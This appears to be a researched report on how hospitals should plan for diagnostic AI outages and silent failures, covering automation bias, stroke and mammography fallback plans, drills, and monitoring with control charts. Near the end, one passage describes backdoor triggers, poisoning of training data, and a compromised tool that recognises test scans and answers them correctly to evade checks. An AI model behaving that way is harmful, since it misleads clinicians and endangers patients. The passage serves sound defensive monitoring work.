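### When doctors accept a wrong answer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer, needs a different remedy from lost skill. Switching off a faulty AI tool ends the bias but exposes any skill clinicians have lost.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

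| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment exaggerates the everyday risk, since the AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of tools in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. But it shows that a radiologist reviewing the output of a tool that has started to fail may not catch its errors.

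An AI that flags nothing can also mislead doctors. In another small study in Sánchez's review, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If a hospital's bleed detector gets worse without anyone noticing, radiologists may similarly miss bleeds they would have found on their own, and the hospital could be worse off than during an outage until someone switches the detector off.

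Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert.

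### When the AI is better than the people who replace it

A clinician working by hand may be less accurate than AI as well as slower. Fallback planning often assumes the clinician is at least as accurate, which is becoming harder to defend. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

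If the emergency figures applied to a hospital that let such a system make the diagnosis, an outage would lead to 33 more wrong diagnoses in every 100 cases. Extra staff would shorten the queue but wouldn't make the diagnoses more accurate.

A large gap in accuracy between the AI and physicians also makes it harder to decide whether to switch off a suspect system. Suppose a faulty update lowers the AI's accuracy from 80% to 60%. It would still be right more often than physicians, at 47%, so switching it off would produce more errors overall. But the hospital wouldn't know the new accuracy. It might be 30%, or the faulty version might do well on most patients and miss every stroke in people under 40. An attacker could also choose which patients the errors affect. Switching the system off is easier to justify when the errors could be deadly or concentrated in one group of patients, and when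 a specialist can take over.

The Microsoft study can't show how large the loss would be in a real hospital. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual and instructive, and few hospitals see many of them in a week. The more typical emergency cases partly address this problem, but simulated patients don't forget when the pain began, arrive unconscious or get worse while waiting for a scan. The physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital that loses its AI can call a neurologist. A wrong first diagnosis may also do little harm if the treatment would have been the same or a doctor corrects it the next morning.

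The effect also depends on how the hospital uses the AI. If physicians make the final decision, an outage removes only the improvement the AI makes to their work. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. They scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Losing access would have lowered the physicians' scores by about two points, even though the model alone outscored unaided physicians by 18. GPT-4 is now old, and physicians may benefit more from newer systems, but a model could still help doctors less than its accuracy suggests if they can't tell which advice to accept.

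Trials with real patients show smaller differences than Microsoft's simulations. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Going back to the standard method could mean finding about one fewer cancer for every 700 women screened. That risk is small during a two-day outage, and the service could avoid most of it by postponing appointments, but over six months the loss would be serious. It would also be serious if the second radiologist had left and only one read each mammogram.

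## What should a hospital's fallback plan for diagnostic AI contain?

A fallback plan sets out how staff will keep diagnosing patients when an AI tool stops working or becomes unreliable. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to write one for every AI system in a critical workflow, and wants the staff who would use the plan to show that they can carry it out. Its governance guide lists what a plan should cover but doesn't include a finished plan, so the examples below are hypothetical. They combine the council's requirements with downtime procedures that hospitals have used or rehearsed.

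### What the hospital would lose, hour by hour

Planning starts with a list of AI tools and whatever relies on each one. *Hospital Preparedness for Unplanned Information Technology Downtime Events* (2018), a toolkit from the Massachusetts General Hospital Center for Disaster Medicine, recommends drawing a technical map of the servers and connections a system needs, and an operational map of what the hospital can't do without that system. IT staff can draw the technical map, but the operational one has to come from people who do the work. They may know, for example, that emergency doctors stopped phoning the stroke specialist once the AI began sending alerts.

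For each tool, the council asks how critical it is, what could replace it, and whether staff can still do the job by hand. It also asks what harm would result after an hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and a week without the tool. Hospitals should repeat this assessment every year, and whenever the tool's role changes.

The hospital in the earlier example does 60 head scans and sees three bleeds a day. It also checks four patients a day for a blocked brain artery and finds about three blockages a week. Its breast-screening unit takes 1,000 mammograms over a five-day week.

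| Tool | 1 hour | 24 hours | 72 hours | 1 week | RTO with a working fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke detector | Usually no patient affected | 4 scans without an alert | 12 scans, about one with a blockage | 28 scans, about three with a blockage | 72 hours |
| Bleed detector | 2 or 3 scans read in order of arrival | 60 scans, three with a bleed | 180 scans, nine with a bleed | 420 scans, 21 with a bleed | 1 week |
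| Mammogram reader | No effect | 176 readings behind | 528 readings behind | 880 readings behind | 2 weeks |

These figures show how many patients an outage could affect. Clinicians then have to judge what a delay would do to those patients, because twenty minutes matters for a blocked artery but not for a mammogram.

The last column gives the recovery time objective (RTO), the longest the tool may be down before the harm becomes unacceptable. The RTO depends heavily on the fallback. If nobody phones the specialist about suspected strokes, an hour without the stroke detector may be too long. If the scanner technician phones about each one, the hospital can probably manage for three days before the night calls wear the specialist out. But the calls have to begin within minutes, so the plan also needs a deadline for starting the fallback.

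A supplier may miss a recovery time objective (RTO) of 72 hours. A speaker at a 2026 radiology conference cited a 2015 study in which about 30% of unplanned radiology IT outages lasted at least 12 hours, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026). After a cyberattack in 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center took 40 days to restore access to scans, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*. A plan should therefore set out what the hospital will do if the RTO is missed, such as hiring temporary staff or sending some patients elsewhere.

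The best substitute for a diagnostic AI is usually the method staff used before they had it, if enough of those staff remain to use it. If the AI is more accurate than the staff on duty, the plan should name a specialist to take over.

### Who may switch the AI off, and how staff find out

In the council's template for responding to AI incidents, the head of security is in command and the chief medical officer or patient safety officer looks after clinical safety. These people will probably be asleep at night, so the plan should also name roles that are staffed at all hours. For the stroke detector, either the duty radiologist or the senior emergency doctor could switch it off and inform the incident leaders afterwards.

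Staff then need a message that tells them what to do, such as "Stroke alerts off since 02:10. Technicians: phone the stroke specialist after every suspected-stroke scan. Scans and patient records are working normally. Next update at 03:00." The third sentence is meant to keep staff from switching to paper unnecessarily. The message also has to reach people outside the building, such as a specialist on call at home who would otherwise assume that no alerts meant no suspected strokes.

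Some staff will notice the failure before any message arrives. The MGH Center for Disaster Medicine expects them to be able to start downtime procedures on their own, using printed tools that resemble their normal ones. In 2022, experts convened by AMC PSO, a US patient-safety organisation for academic medical centres, recommended attaching short instructions to the carts that hold downtime supplies, noting that hospitals were using more temporary staff, who may have missed the annual training. For the stroke detector, a laminated card beside the scanner would be enough.

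### Separate instructions for three situations

A plan whose only instruction is "revert to manual reading" won't work if the archive that holds the scans is also down, and it could be dangerous if the AI is still running and displaying wrong answers. The table gives separate instructions for each situation.

| | AI unavailable | AI below its accuracy threshold | AI lost with the imaging archive or patient record |
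|---|---|---|---|
| What staff notice | "Not assessed" on new scans, or no alerts | Often nothing until someone counts the errors | Scans or records won't open |
| What to do with the AI | Leave it off until it passes a test | Switch it off and hide its recent results | Leave it disconnected |
| Where radiologists read | At their usual workstations | At their usual workstations | At the scanner's own screen |
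| Reading order | Urgent cases by phone, the rest in order of arrival | The same, plus recent scans that the AI didn't flag | Only scans that can't wait |
| How results reach doctors | As usual | As usual, with a call about any corrected result | By phone, with a short paper report |
| Extra help | More readers if the queue grows | A team to review earlier patients | Runners to carry paper, and partner hospitals |

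Staff may not know at first which column applies. They can check quickly by trying to open a recent scan and the patient's record on another workstation. If either fails to open, the right-hand column applies. If the cause may be a cyberattack, AMC PSO advises assuming at first that attackers have compromised everything.

**AI below its accuracy threshold.** The council wants hospitals to set limits in advance, citing a sepsis model whose sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.60. Such a fall takes a long time to measure when the condition is rare. The example hospital sees only about 12 blockages a month, so it would do better to count confirmed misses.

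If a hospital suspends its stroke detector after two misses among 12 blockages in a month, it would suspend a sound tool with 95% sensitivity by chance in about one month in eight, and a faulty one with 80% sensitivity in about seven months in ten. With a limit of three misses, it would suspend the sound tool in only about one month in 50, but would catch the faulty one less than half the time.

The stricter rule is better for the stroke detector because suspending it adds about four phone calls a day. A screening unit that would fall 880 readings behind each week might reasonably want stronger evidence before suspending its tool. Either unit should suspend its tool immediately if it suspects tampering.

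**A hospital can lose its AI along with its image archive or patient records.** This happened in 2020, when the Cleveland Clinic's referral network disconnected one of its hospitals to stop ransomware from spreading. Radiologists viewed images on the scanners' own screens, wrote orders and reports on paper, stored images on discs, and communicated by phone and fax. When the network returned, staff had to send the images to the archive manually and dictate the reports again.

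*Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ulm University Hospital in Germany prepared for a similar attack. The hospital expected X-ray, CT and MRI machines to keep working, with images visible only at the machine. The software that processes scans afterwards would stop, including programs that map blood flow in a stroke patient's brain and programs that look for abnormalities in the lungs. On average, departments were expected to work at a quarter to a third of normal capacity.

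At that rate, the hospital in this example could do 15 to 20 of its usual 60 head scans a day. It would have to postpone routine scans and ask ambulances to go elsewhere, which Ulm's plan does early on. The report from the AAPM, an association of medical physicists, suggests that doctors give each patient a priority from 1 to 3 in normal times, so that a list is ready when they need it. The hospital has to keep a copy of the list outside the patient record, or the list will become unavailable with the rest of the record.

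Remote reading also stops, so a hospital whose night radiologist works from home needs someone who can come in and read at the scanner, or an agreement to transfer patients.

### A one-page plan for a stroke detector

In this example, scans and records still work. The night radiologist covers several hospitals remotely, and the stroke specialist is on call at home.

| Step | Instructions |
|---|---|
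| Trigger | The worklist still shows "not assessed" five minutes after a suspected-stroke scan, the hourly test alert doesn't arrive, or the duty radiologist or senior emergency doctor switches the tool off. |
| Minutes 0–5 | The scanner technician phones the stroke specialist about every suspected-stroke scan since the last successful test. |
| Minutes 5–10 | The technician tells the duty radiologist and the nurse in charge of the emergency department. The nurse writes "stroke alerts off" and the time on the department's board. |
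| Minutes 10–15 | The IT engineer on call confirms that scans still reach the archive, then phones the supplier. If scans aren't arriving, everyone switches to the lost-archive plan. |
| Reading order | Suspected strokes come first, in order of arrival, unless the emergency doctor reports that a patient is getting worse. The specialist looks at each scan immediately, without waiting for the radiologist's report. |
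| Phone escalation | The technician calls the specialist as soon as a scan finishes. If nobody answers within three minutes, the technician calls the second specialist, and three minutes later the regional stroke centre. |
| Staffing | No extra staff for 72 hours, then a second specialist shares the night calls. If the specialist's other hospitals have also lost the tool, the second specialist starts immediately. |
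| Record of affected cases | A paper log beside the scanner lists each patient, the times of arrival, scan and phone call, who answered, and the decision. It begins with the first scan after the last successful test. |
| Return to normal | The supplier explains the cause. Twenty archived scans give the expected results, and a test alert reaches the specialist's phone. The duty radiologist and the IT lead both approve the restart. Technicians keep phoning for another 24 hours, and a radiologist reviews the log for late treatment. |

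The log is based on the conference talk by Ellen Sun, an emergency radiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, as reported by AuntMinnie. She recommended one central record of examinations, the radiologists who read them, critical findings and the time of each call. With this record, staff can find affected patients later without relying on memory.

The technician may be positioning the next patient and not notice that an alert hasn't arrived, which is why the trigger includes an automatic test. Some stroke products let the specialist view scans on a phone. If that app fails along with the AI, the specialist will get the call but be unable to see the scans. The hospital needs a separate way to view scans from home, and the specialist should try it before it is needed.

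The staffing row also provides less cover than it appears to. If several hospitals share a specialist and all lose the tool at once, that specialist will get calls from all of them, so the hospitals should agree in advance who the second specialist will be.

### When a screening unit has too few readers

The stroke plan needs hardly any extra staff. A breast screening plan may need several radiologists, because the unit may have used AI to manage with fewer. Under double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, 1,000 mammograms a week require 2,000 readings. If AI has cut the readings by 44% and the unit has reduced its staff to match, the remaining radiologists can do 1,120 a week. An outage would leave 880 readings a week uncovered, which is the work of more than four radiologists at 200 readings each.

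The 44% comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The AI's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also highlighted suspicious areas for them. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the group with standard double reading, for almost the same number of women.

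Another unit's gap could be larger or smaller, because each unit decides how suspicious a mammogram must be to get a second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, lists reductions in readings from about 38% in one UK region to 63% in a Danish simulation. A unit with a 63% reduction would be 1,260 readings short each week.

The unit has four main ways to respond:

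| Response | Effect on 1,000 mammograms a week | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 560 get two readings and 440 wait | The backlog is slow to clear |
| Borrowed readers | All get two readings if the unit finds 880 elsewhere | Few radiologists are free |
| Single reading | All get one reading, with 120 readings to spare | Radiologists will probably miss more cancers |
| A second AI tool | About 1,120 readings again | Cost, and weaknesses that both tools may share |

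**Delay** is safest for a short outage, because most women can wait a week or two for a screening result. But after two weeks, 880 women are waiting, and when the AI returns, the unit has only enough staff for new arrivals. Reading the backlog with AI takes about 990 readings. If everyone works 10% overtime, the unit can do 112 extra readings a week and catch up in about nine weeks. Sending fewer invitations would help, but many women will already have appointments.

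**Borrowed readers**, radiologists from other units, preserve the normal standard of care, but the shortage of radiologists that makes AI attractive also makes them hard to find. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on breast imaging, notes that several countries already struggle to sustain double reading. The most valuable agreement is with a unit that uses a different AI product, or none. The borrowed radiologists need logins and access to earlier mammograms before an outage.

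**Single reading** fits the unit's capacity almost exactly, but MASAI doesn't show that it is safe without AI. Many women in the trial's AI group had only one radiologist, but the AI had selected those women and also examined their mammograms. Without the AI, one radiologist would read every woman's mammogram alone. European guidelines recommend double reading, and Germany's screening programme requires two independent readers, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Where the rules allow single reading, the unit could use its 120 spare readings for women at highest risk and for mammograms that the first radiologist found difficult.

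**A second AI tool** could restore capacity within hours, but only if the unit has already tested it and chosen its settings. Whether it helps depends on why the first tool failed. If a supplier's server is down, a tool on a different cloud service will probably work. If the first tool became inaccurate after the unit bought new mammography machines, the second may have the same problem, especially if its developers trained it on similar images. The unit would also pay all year for a product it may never use.

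A sensible plan would combine these methods. The unit could delay routine results for the first week while it arranges to borrow readers, and prioritize readings for women with a higher risk of cancer. It could also cut its staff by less than 44%. Each extra radiologist it keeps reduces the weekly gap by 200 readings and could do other work in normal times.

Returning to double reading is an acceptable fallback in terms of accuracy. The final analysis of the MASAI trial, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has failed to find them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double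 Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Double reading found fewer cancers at screening, but if the fallback lasts only a few weeks, the shortage of readers is a bigger problem than the difference in accuracy.

### Is an annual drill enough?

The Health Sector Coordinating Council requires testing each manual fallback at least once a year, and more often for high-risk and critical systems. The test can be a live drill or a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a scenario. For cyberattacks, AMC PSO recommends testing response and recovery plans at least annually and "preferably quarterly".

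If the hospital has 15 scanner technicians and each drill involves the three on duty, one drill a year would take at least five years to reach them all, even if nobody left. Four short drills a year could reach 12 of them. Some drills should take place at night or at weekends, because Sun warned that radiologists working after hours are more likely to face an outage and have fewer colleagues to help.

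Talking through a plan can reveal that two people each expect the other to phone the supplier, but staff need to practise the plan to find problems such as a phone with no signal. At Ulm, four departments and the command team held a three-hour exercise to practise for a 72-hour outage. They found that mobile reception was unreliable in parts of the buildings. A planned video conference also failed because too many of the emergency phones couldn't connect to the internet. The hospital has since replaced the phones.

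Most of Ulm's improvement came before the exercise. Over eight months, planners examined each department's dependence on IT and wrote procedures for working on paper. The share of units with a plan for an IT failure rose from 1.7% to 86.7%. Pfenninger and colleagues concluded that this preparation mattered more than the exercise. Staff rated the exercise's usefulness at 85 on a scale from 0 to 100, but they still lacked confidence in the hospital's readiness, which they rated at 34.

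Ulm couldn't switch off its real network without endangering patients, so a second team practised alongside the normal one. Drills for a single AI tool can be more realistic. A hospital could stop the stroke alerts for an afternoon and have technicians phone the specialist instead. Another doctor could watch the AI's results, hidden from the team, and step in if the team overlooks a blockage. The team could then measure how long each scan took to reach the specialist and compare that with a target set beforehand.

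Annual testing is probably enough for a low-risk tool with an easy substitute. For a stroke detector, it would be better to run one full drill a year, a short one each quarter, and a test call to the specialist each month. The hospital should also repeat the drill after an update that changes how the tool alerts people. No study appears to have compared schedules, so these intervals are based on judgement.

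### Keeping skills through work without AI

Drills test whether staff know the procedure, but they don't keep a radiologist good at finding blockages. The council calls skill loss "a particularly insidious form" of dependence because it weakens the fallback over time. The colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill doctors lose, but regular practice is an easy precaution.

A hospital can hide the AI's result from the radiologist until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the specialist still gets the alert immediately. The hospital can also continuously measure how well its radiologists perform unaided, which helps it judge whether the fallback is safe.

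With rare conditions, this may not provide enough practice. If five radiologists share 150 blockages a year, each sees about 30. Hiding the AI's result on one scan in ten would give each of them only three blockages a year to find without it. The hospital could add 20 archived scans per radiologist each quarter, half of them with a blockage, to bring each radiologist's total to 43 blockages a year. Radiologists will know they're being tested and may try harder than usual, so their scores may somewhat overstate their normal performance.

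Trainees need more than occasional practice, because they may have no earlier skill to maintain. A department could have them read a set number of scans without AI before they begin using it. There is little evidence on what that number should be.

### When several tools fail together

When tools that share a cloud service stop at the same time, fallback plans that look reasonable separately can require the same staff. For example, the plans for the bleed detector and for a tool that sorts chest X-rays might both be to call in a second radiologist. If only one radiologist is available to call in, one of the plans will fail.

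The hospital can find such conflicts by adding up the staff that all the plans require on each shift. It must then decide which work comes first. The second radiologist might read head scans until the queue is manageable, while emergency doctors make a first assessment of chest X-rays themselves.

One tool's failure can also disrupt others. The council describes a triage agent whose failure spreads to the agents that manage beds and staffing. If the triage agent sends nothing, the bed-management agent may interpret the missing data as a lack of new patients and give away beds that emergency patients will need. A safer design would make the bed-management agent stop and ask a person when its input is missing. Until the hospital has tested that safeguard, the fallback plan for the triage agent should require staff to switch off the bed-management agent too. The council recommends mapping these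 connections and including failures of several systems in tabletop exercises.

### What a small hospital can afford

No survey appears to have counted how many hospitals have fallback plans for AI, though related surveys suggest that many are poorly prepared. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (August 2026) surveyed just over two dozen US health-system leaders and reported significant gaps in strategy, validation and testing environments. Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025), a market-research press release, covers 182 hospitals. Half planned to spend no more than 4.2% of their budgets for IT, quality and safety on overseeing AI, and only 22% were highly confident that they could produce a full audit trail within 30 days. These measures are weak evidence about fallback plans, because a hospital could do badly on them and still have useful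 parts of a plan, such as a good phone list.

A small hospital can't spend eight months preparing, as Ulm did. The council suggests that hospitals with fewer than 200 beds give AI oversight to an existing committee and a part-time coordinator. It adds that they might need a separate AI committee once they have, for example, five AI systems or one that is high-risk. By that threshold, a 25-bed hospital whose only AI system is a stroke detector would need its own committee, which seems excessive. The hospital can set its own threshold, and its time would be better spent on the fallback plan.

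A plan for one tool needs at least a printed page, a paper log, a phone list and someone responsible for updating them. Writing the page might take a day. Four half-hour drills a year with four people add eight hours of staff time. *Technical Assistance Request* (2025), from ASPR TRACIE, a US government information service for health emergencies, lists free procedures, order forms and report templates that other radiology departments use during downtime. Most are for a failed archive or patient record system, so the hospital would have to add instructions for AI.

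Losing the archive is harder for a small hospital, because it may have no radiologist on site to read images at the scanner. Its realistic fallback is another hospital, and the two should agree in advance which patients to transfer, who accepts them at night, and how to send the images, for instance on a disc in the ambulance. The receiving hospital should check that it can open the disc and that it could still help if the same outage affected its own systems. AMC PSO suggests that hospitals in a region consider joint tabletop drills, which would let a small hospital test the agreement without organising its own exercise.

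## What should a hospital do if its AI has been giving wrong answers unnoticed?

A hospital that discovers a silent failure should stop using the AI, copy it before anyone repairs it, and look for patients it may have harmed. The fallback plan protects only patients who arrive after that. Unlike an outage, a silent failure has no obvious start time. It may have begun last week or last year, and by the time anyone notices, doctors have already treated patients or sent them home.

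Suppose a large hospital does 160 head scans a day, eight of which show a bleed, and, for simplicity, that its bleed detector normally flags those eight and no others. Then a fault makes it miss a quarter of the bleeds. It now flags six scans a day, and the other two patients with a bleed wait in order of arrival instead of going to the top of the list. The hospital could discover the fault in several ways.

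| Check | What it can miss | Time to notice in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often the tool runs | Wrong answers from a tool that still runs | Never |
| Count its flags | Lost flags that new false ones replace; errors in a small group of patients | About 18 days |
| Run stored test cases | Problems with new scanners or patients; targeted attacks | A day |
| Compare flags with radiologists' reports | Bleeds that the radiologist missed too | A few days, if software does the comparing |
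| Compare flags with final diagnoses | Patients who went to another hospital | Weeks or months |
| Ask clinicians to report errors | Errors that nobody recognises or reports | Unpredictable |
| Wait for the supplier's alert | Faults that affect only one site | Unpredictable |

### What monitoring has caught so far

The easiest check is to count how often each algorithm runs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself. From weekly counts, the clinic found that two had stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the name of a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. Before the clinic began systematic monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

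Clinicians' reports are useful but incomplete. Mayo staff filed tickets when a tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, but each case looked like a one-off until an annual review showed that many of the failures came from a new type of CT scanner, whose images were too large for the tool. Those staff could see that they had no result, but a missed bleed is harder to notice. About half of all patient-safety events go unreported, according to US government data cited in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026).

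Comparing the tool's flags with radiologists' reports is more systematic, though nobody has time to read 160 reports a day. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used nine language models to read the reports of 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals and check a commercial bleed detector. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the models and the detector disagreed. They found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to settle whether there was a bleed. Of the remaining reports that described a bleed, the best model recognised 85%. Some models mistook swelling of the scalp for bleeding inside the skull, so a person would still have to check the mismatches.

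A bigger problem is that the radiologists had seen the detector's result before they wrote their reports. If a radiologist trusts a missing flag and overlooks the bleed, the report will repeat the tool's mistake. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, measured how often readers accepted AI results for chest X-rays over ten sessions in three months. Agreement didn't rise at one NHS site, but at the other it rose from about 70% to a little over 80%, by their model's estimate. With only four readers per site and no correct answers to compare against, the study can't show whether the increase in trust was justified. Either way, a hospital shouldn't treat rising agreement as proof that its tool is getting better.

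Final diagnoses are more independent of the AI, but they can arrive too late to serve as an alarm. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, says that checks needing confirmed outcomes are better suited to periodic audits. If the AI reports normal scans by itself, there is also no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection. If the bleed detector worked that way, re-reading ten of its 154 unflagged scans a day would find a missed bleed about once every eight days.

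Hospitals can't count on the supplier to alert them. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after launch. However, MedTech Dive reports on a study that linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors.

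Reports to regulators are hard to interpret. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a surgical navigation system that had eight reports of malfunctions or injury in about three years. After its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 such reports. The system's current owner denies any causal link, and the reports may be incomplete and aren't meant to establish causes. A hospital could not have determined from them whether to stop using the system.

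### Why losing a quarter of the flags takes 18 days to notice

Hospitals can monitor the AI's flags with control charts, a method from manufacturing that separates unusual changes from ordinary variation. Suppose the AI flags an average of eight bleeds a day. If bleeds arrive at random, the standard deviation of the daily count is about the square root of eight, or 2.8. A day with six flags is less than one standard deviation below average, which is ordinary variation.

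The fall becomes visible only as it accumulates. After *n* days the hospital has lost 2*n* flags, while the standard deviation of the total is √(8*n*). A common rule is to raise an alarm when the shortfall reaches three standard deviations. That happens when 2*n* = 3√(8*n*), or *n* = 18. Over 18 days, a healthy tool would raise about 144 flags, with a standard deviation of 12, so the alarm sounds at 108. The faulty tool averages 108 flags over the same period, so it has about an even chance of triggering the alarm by then. By that point, it has failed to flag about 36 patients whom a healthy tool would have flagged.

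An alarm set at two standard deviations would cut this to eight days and 16 patients. It would also produce about one false alarm a year, even if staff checked the count only once every eight days.

By the same calculation, if a tool begins to miss a fraction *f* of cases, the hospital loses about 9/*f* flags before the three-deviation alarm goes off, however many scans it does. That is 36 flags if the tool misses a quarter of cases and 90 if it misses a tenth. A smaller hospital with three bleeds a day would also lose 36 flags if its tool missed a quarter of them, but it would take 48 days to notice.

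This is a strong argument for hospitals to pool their counts. If ten of the larger hospitals receive the same faulty update and monitor separately, they lose about 360 flags in total. If they pool their counts, they lose 36 and notice the fault in about two days. Luis and colleagues designed their system for this kind of sharing, with each hospital keeping its own images and sending out only summary figures.

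Real counts vary more than those in the example, because icy pavements lead to more head injuries and the number of false flags also varies. Dolin and colleagues recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the incoming data and a fall in accuracy, since flags can drop in a quiet week even when the tool is working. Luis and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, then monitored whether the odds of a positive result doubled or halved. Losing a quarter of flags is a smaller change than their charts were designed to detect.

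The team used charts to track two commercial products on 898 X-rays at one site. The charts showed that the products were stable for most findings, but gave four signals of change. Some of those signals may be false alarms, because each chart had about a 5% chance of one and the team ran many charts.

### Test cases are faster, but an attacker can evade them

The hospital can find this fault much sooner by running 20 archived scans through the detector each day, all with confirmed bleeds that it flagged when it was working properly. If the fault makes the detector miss a random quarter of these bleeds, the chance that it still flags all 20 is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The hospital would almost certainly know within a day, after the fault had left two patients unflagged instead of 36.

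The hospital should draw each day's 20 test scans at random from a larger collection, perhaps 400. If the same 20 were used every day, a model that always gives the same answer to the same image would pass every day after passing once. The hospital should also regularly add images from new scanners to the collection. Otherwise, if it replaces a scanner and the tool does badly on the new images, the tool will still pass every test based on old ones.

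A targeted attack could also go undetected by the daily test on archived scans. Suppose an attacker makes the model ignore a bleed whenever a faint mark appears in the corner of the image, then adds that mark only to certain patients' scans. None of the archived scans has the mark, so the tool passes every day. If the attack hides 5% of bleeds, staff would need more than a year to detect it by counting flags. An intruder who controls the AI server could also make the tool recognise test scans and answer those correctly.

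The hospital can make this harder by sending test scans at irregular times and keeping the list of them in the worklist system, where the AI server can't read it. It also needs a check that doesn't depend on guessing what the attacker did, such as comparing the AI's flags with reports or final diagnoses for real patients.

### The first day

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide gives three immediate steps:

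1. Take the AI out of care, using the off switch or the manual fallback.
2. Preserve the model, its settings and its logs before any repair.
3. Revoke or change the AI's credentials if an attack is possible. These may include its accounts on the image archive and the worklist.

Staff then isolate the AI's data connections, ask the supplier for help and tell clinical leaders. After that, they look for the cause and check whether any other AI system shares the faulty component.

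The second step, preserving evidence, conflicts with restoring the service quickly. An engineer who reinstalls the software at 3 a.m. may have it working by 4 a.m. but may also overwrite the altered file that would have explained the fault. If copying the server takes four hours, one or two patients with a bleed will arrive in that time and wait in the ordinary queue. That is an acceptable delay for evidence about dozens of earlier patients, as long as radiologists are reading scans promptly.

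Disconnecting the server from the network is usually better than switching it off, because some malicious software exists only in memory and is lost when the power goes off. A spare server removes most of the conflict between restoring service and preserving evidence, since engineers can build a clean installation on it while investigators keep the original. If a tool, such as software that controls an insulin pump, has no safe fallback, restoring safe service has to come first.

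If the model runs in the cloud, the hospital can't copy it. It should immediately ask the supplier in writing to keep the exact version and all the logs, because many systems delete old records automatically. Luis and colleagues lost the data behind two of their three kinds of monitoring at one site because the platform kept it for only 30 days. With the same setting, a hospital that discovered a fault 60 days after it began would have no record of the first 30 days.

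### What if tampering is possible but unproved?

The council's incident playbook lists an unusual number of alerts as a sign of failure and an unexplained change in outputs as a sign of compromise. A sudden drop in alerts could indicate either failure or compromise.

One quick test is to run the 36 missed scans through a clean copy of the same version from the supplier. If the clean copy flags them, something has changed in the hospital's copy, its settings or the images on their way to the server. If the clean copy misses them too, the likely explanation is drift or a flaw in the model. An attack is still possible, because someone may have poisoned the training data before the supplier released the model.

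While the answer is uncertain, the hospital should take the steps that cost little if there was no attack. Preserving the evidence, changing credentials and isolating the server take hours. Disconnecting every product from the same supplier or hiring outside investigators costs far more, and the hospital could reserve those for stronger evidence:

- The fingerprint of the model file doesn't match the approved version.
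- Someone changed the alert threshold without authorisation.
- The logs show a login that nobody can explain.
- The errors affect particular patients in a way that no scanner, update or illness accounts for.

The investigation may never establish whether someone tampered with the tool. In that case, the hospital can restore it as if its own systems had been attacked, using a clean copy of the model on a rebuilt server with new credentials. It shouldn't restart the old installation just because nobody has proved tampering. If the hospital suspects the supplier's training data, a clean copy won't help because it was trained on the same data, and the tool should stay off until someone has tested a replacement.

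If the tool is much more accurate than the staff who take over, the hospital should bring in specialists or transfer patients while it investigates.

### Finding the exposure window

The exposure window runs from the start of the fault until the hospital stopped using the AI. Until investigators know when the fault started, they should assume it began just after the last firm evidence that the AI was working, which may be long before anyone became suspicious.

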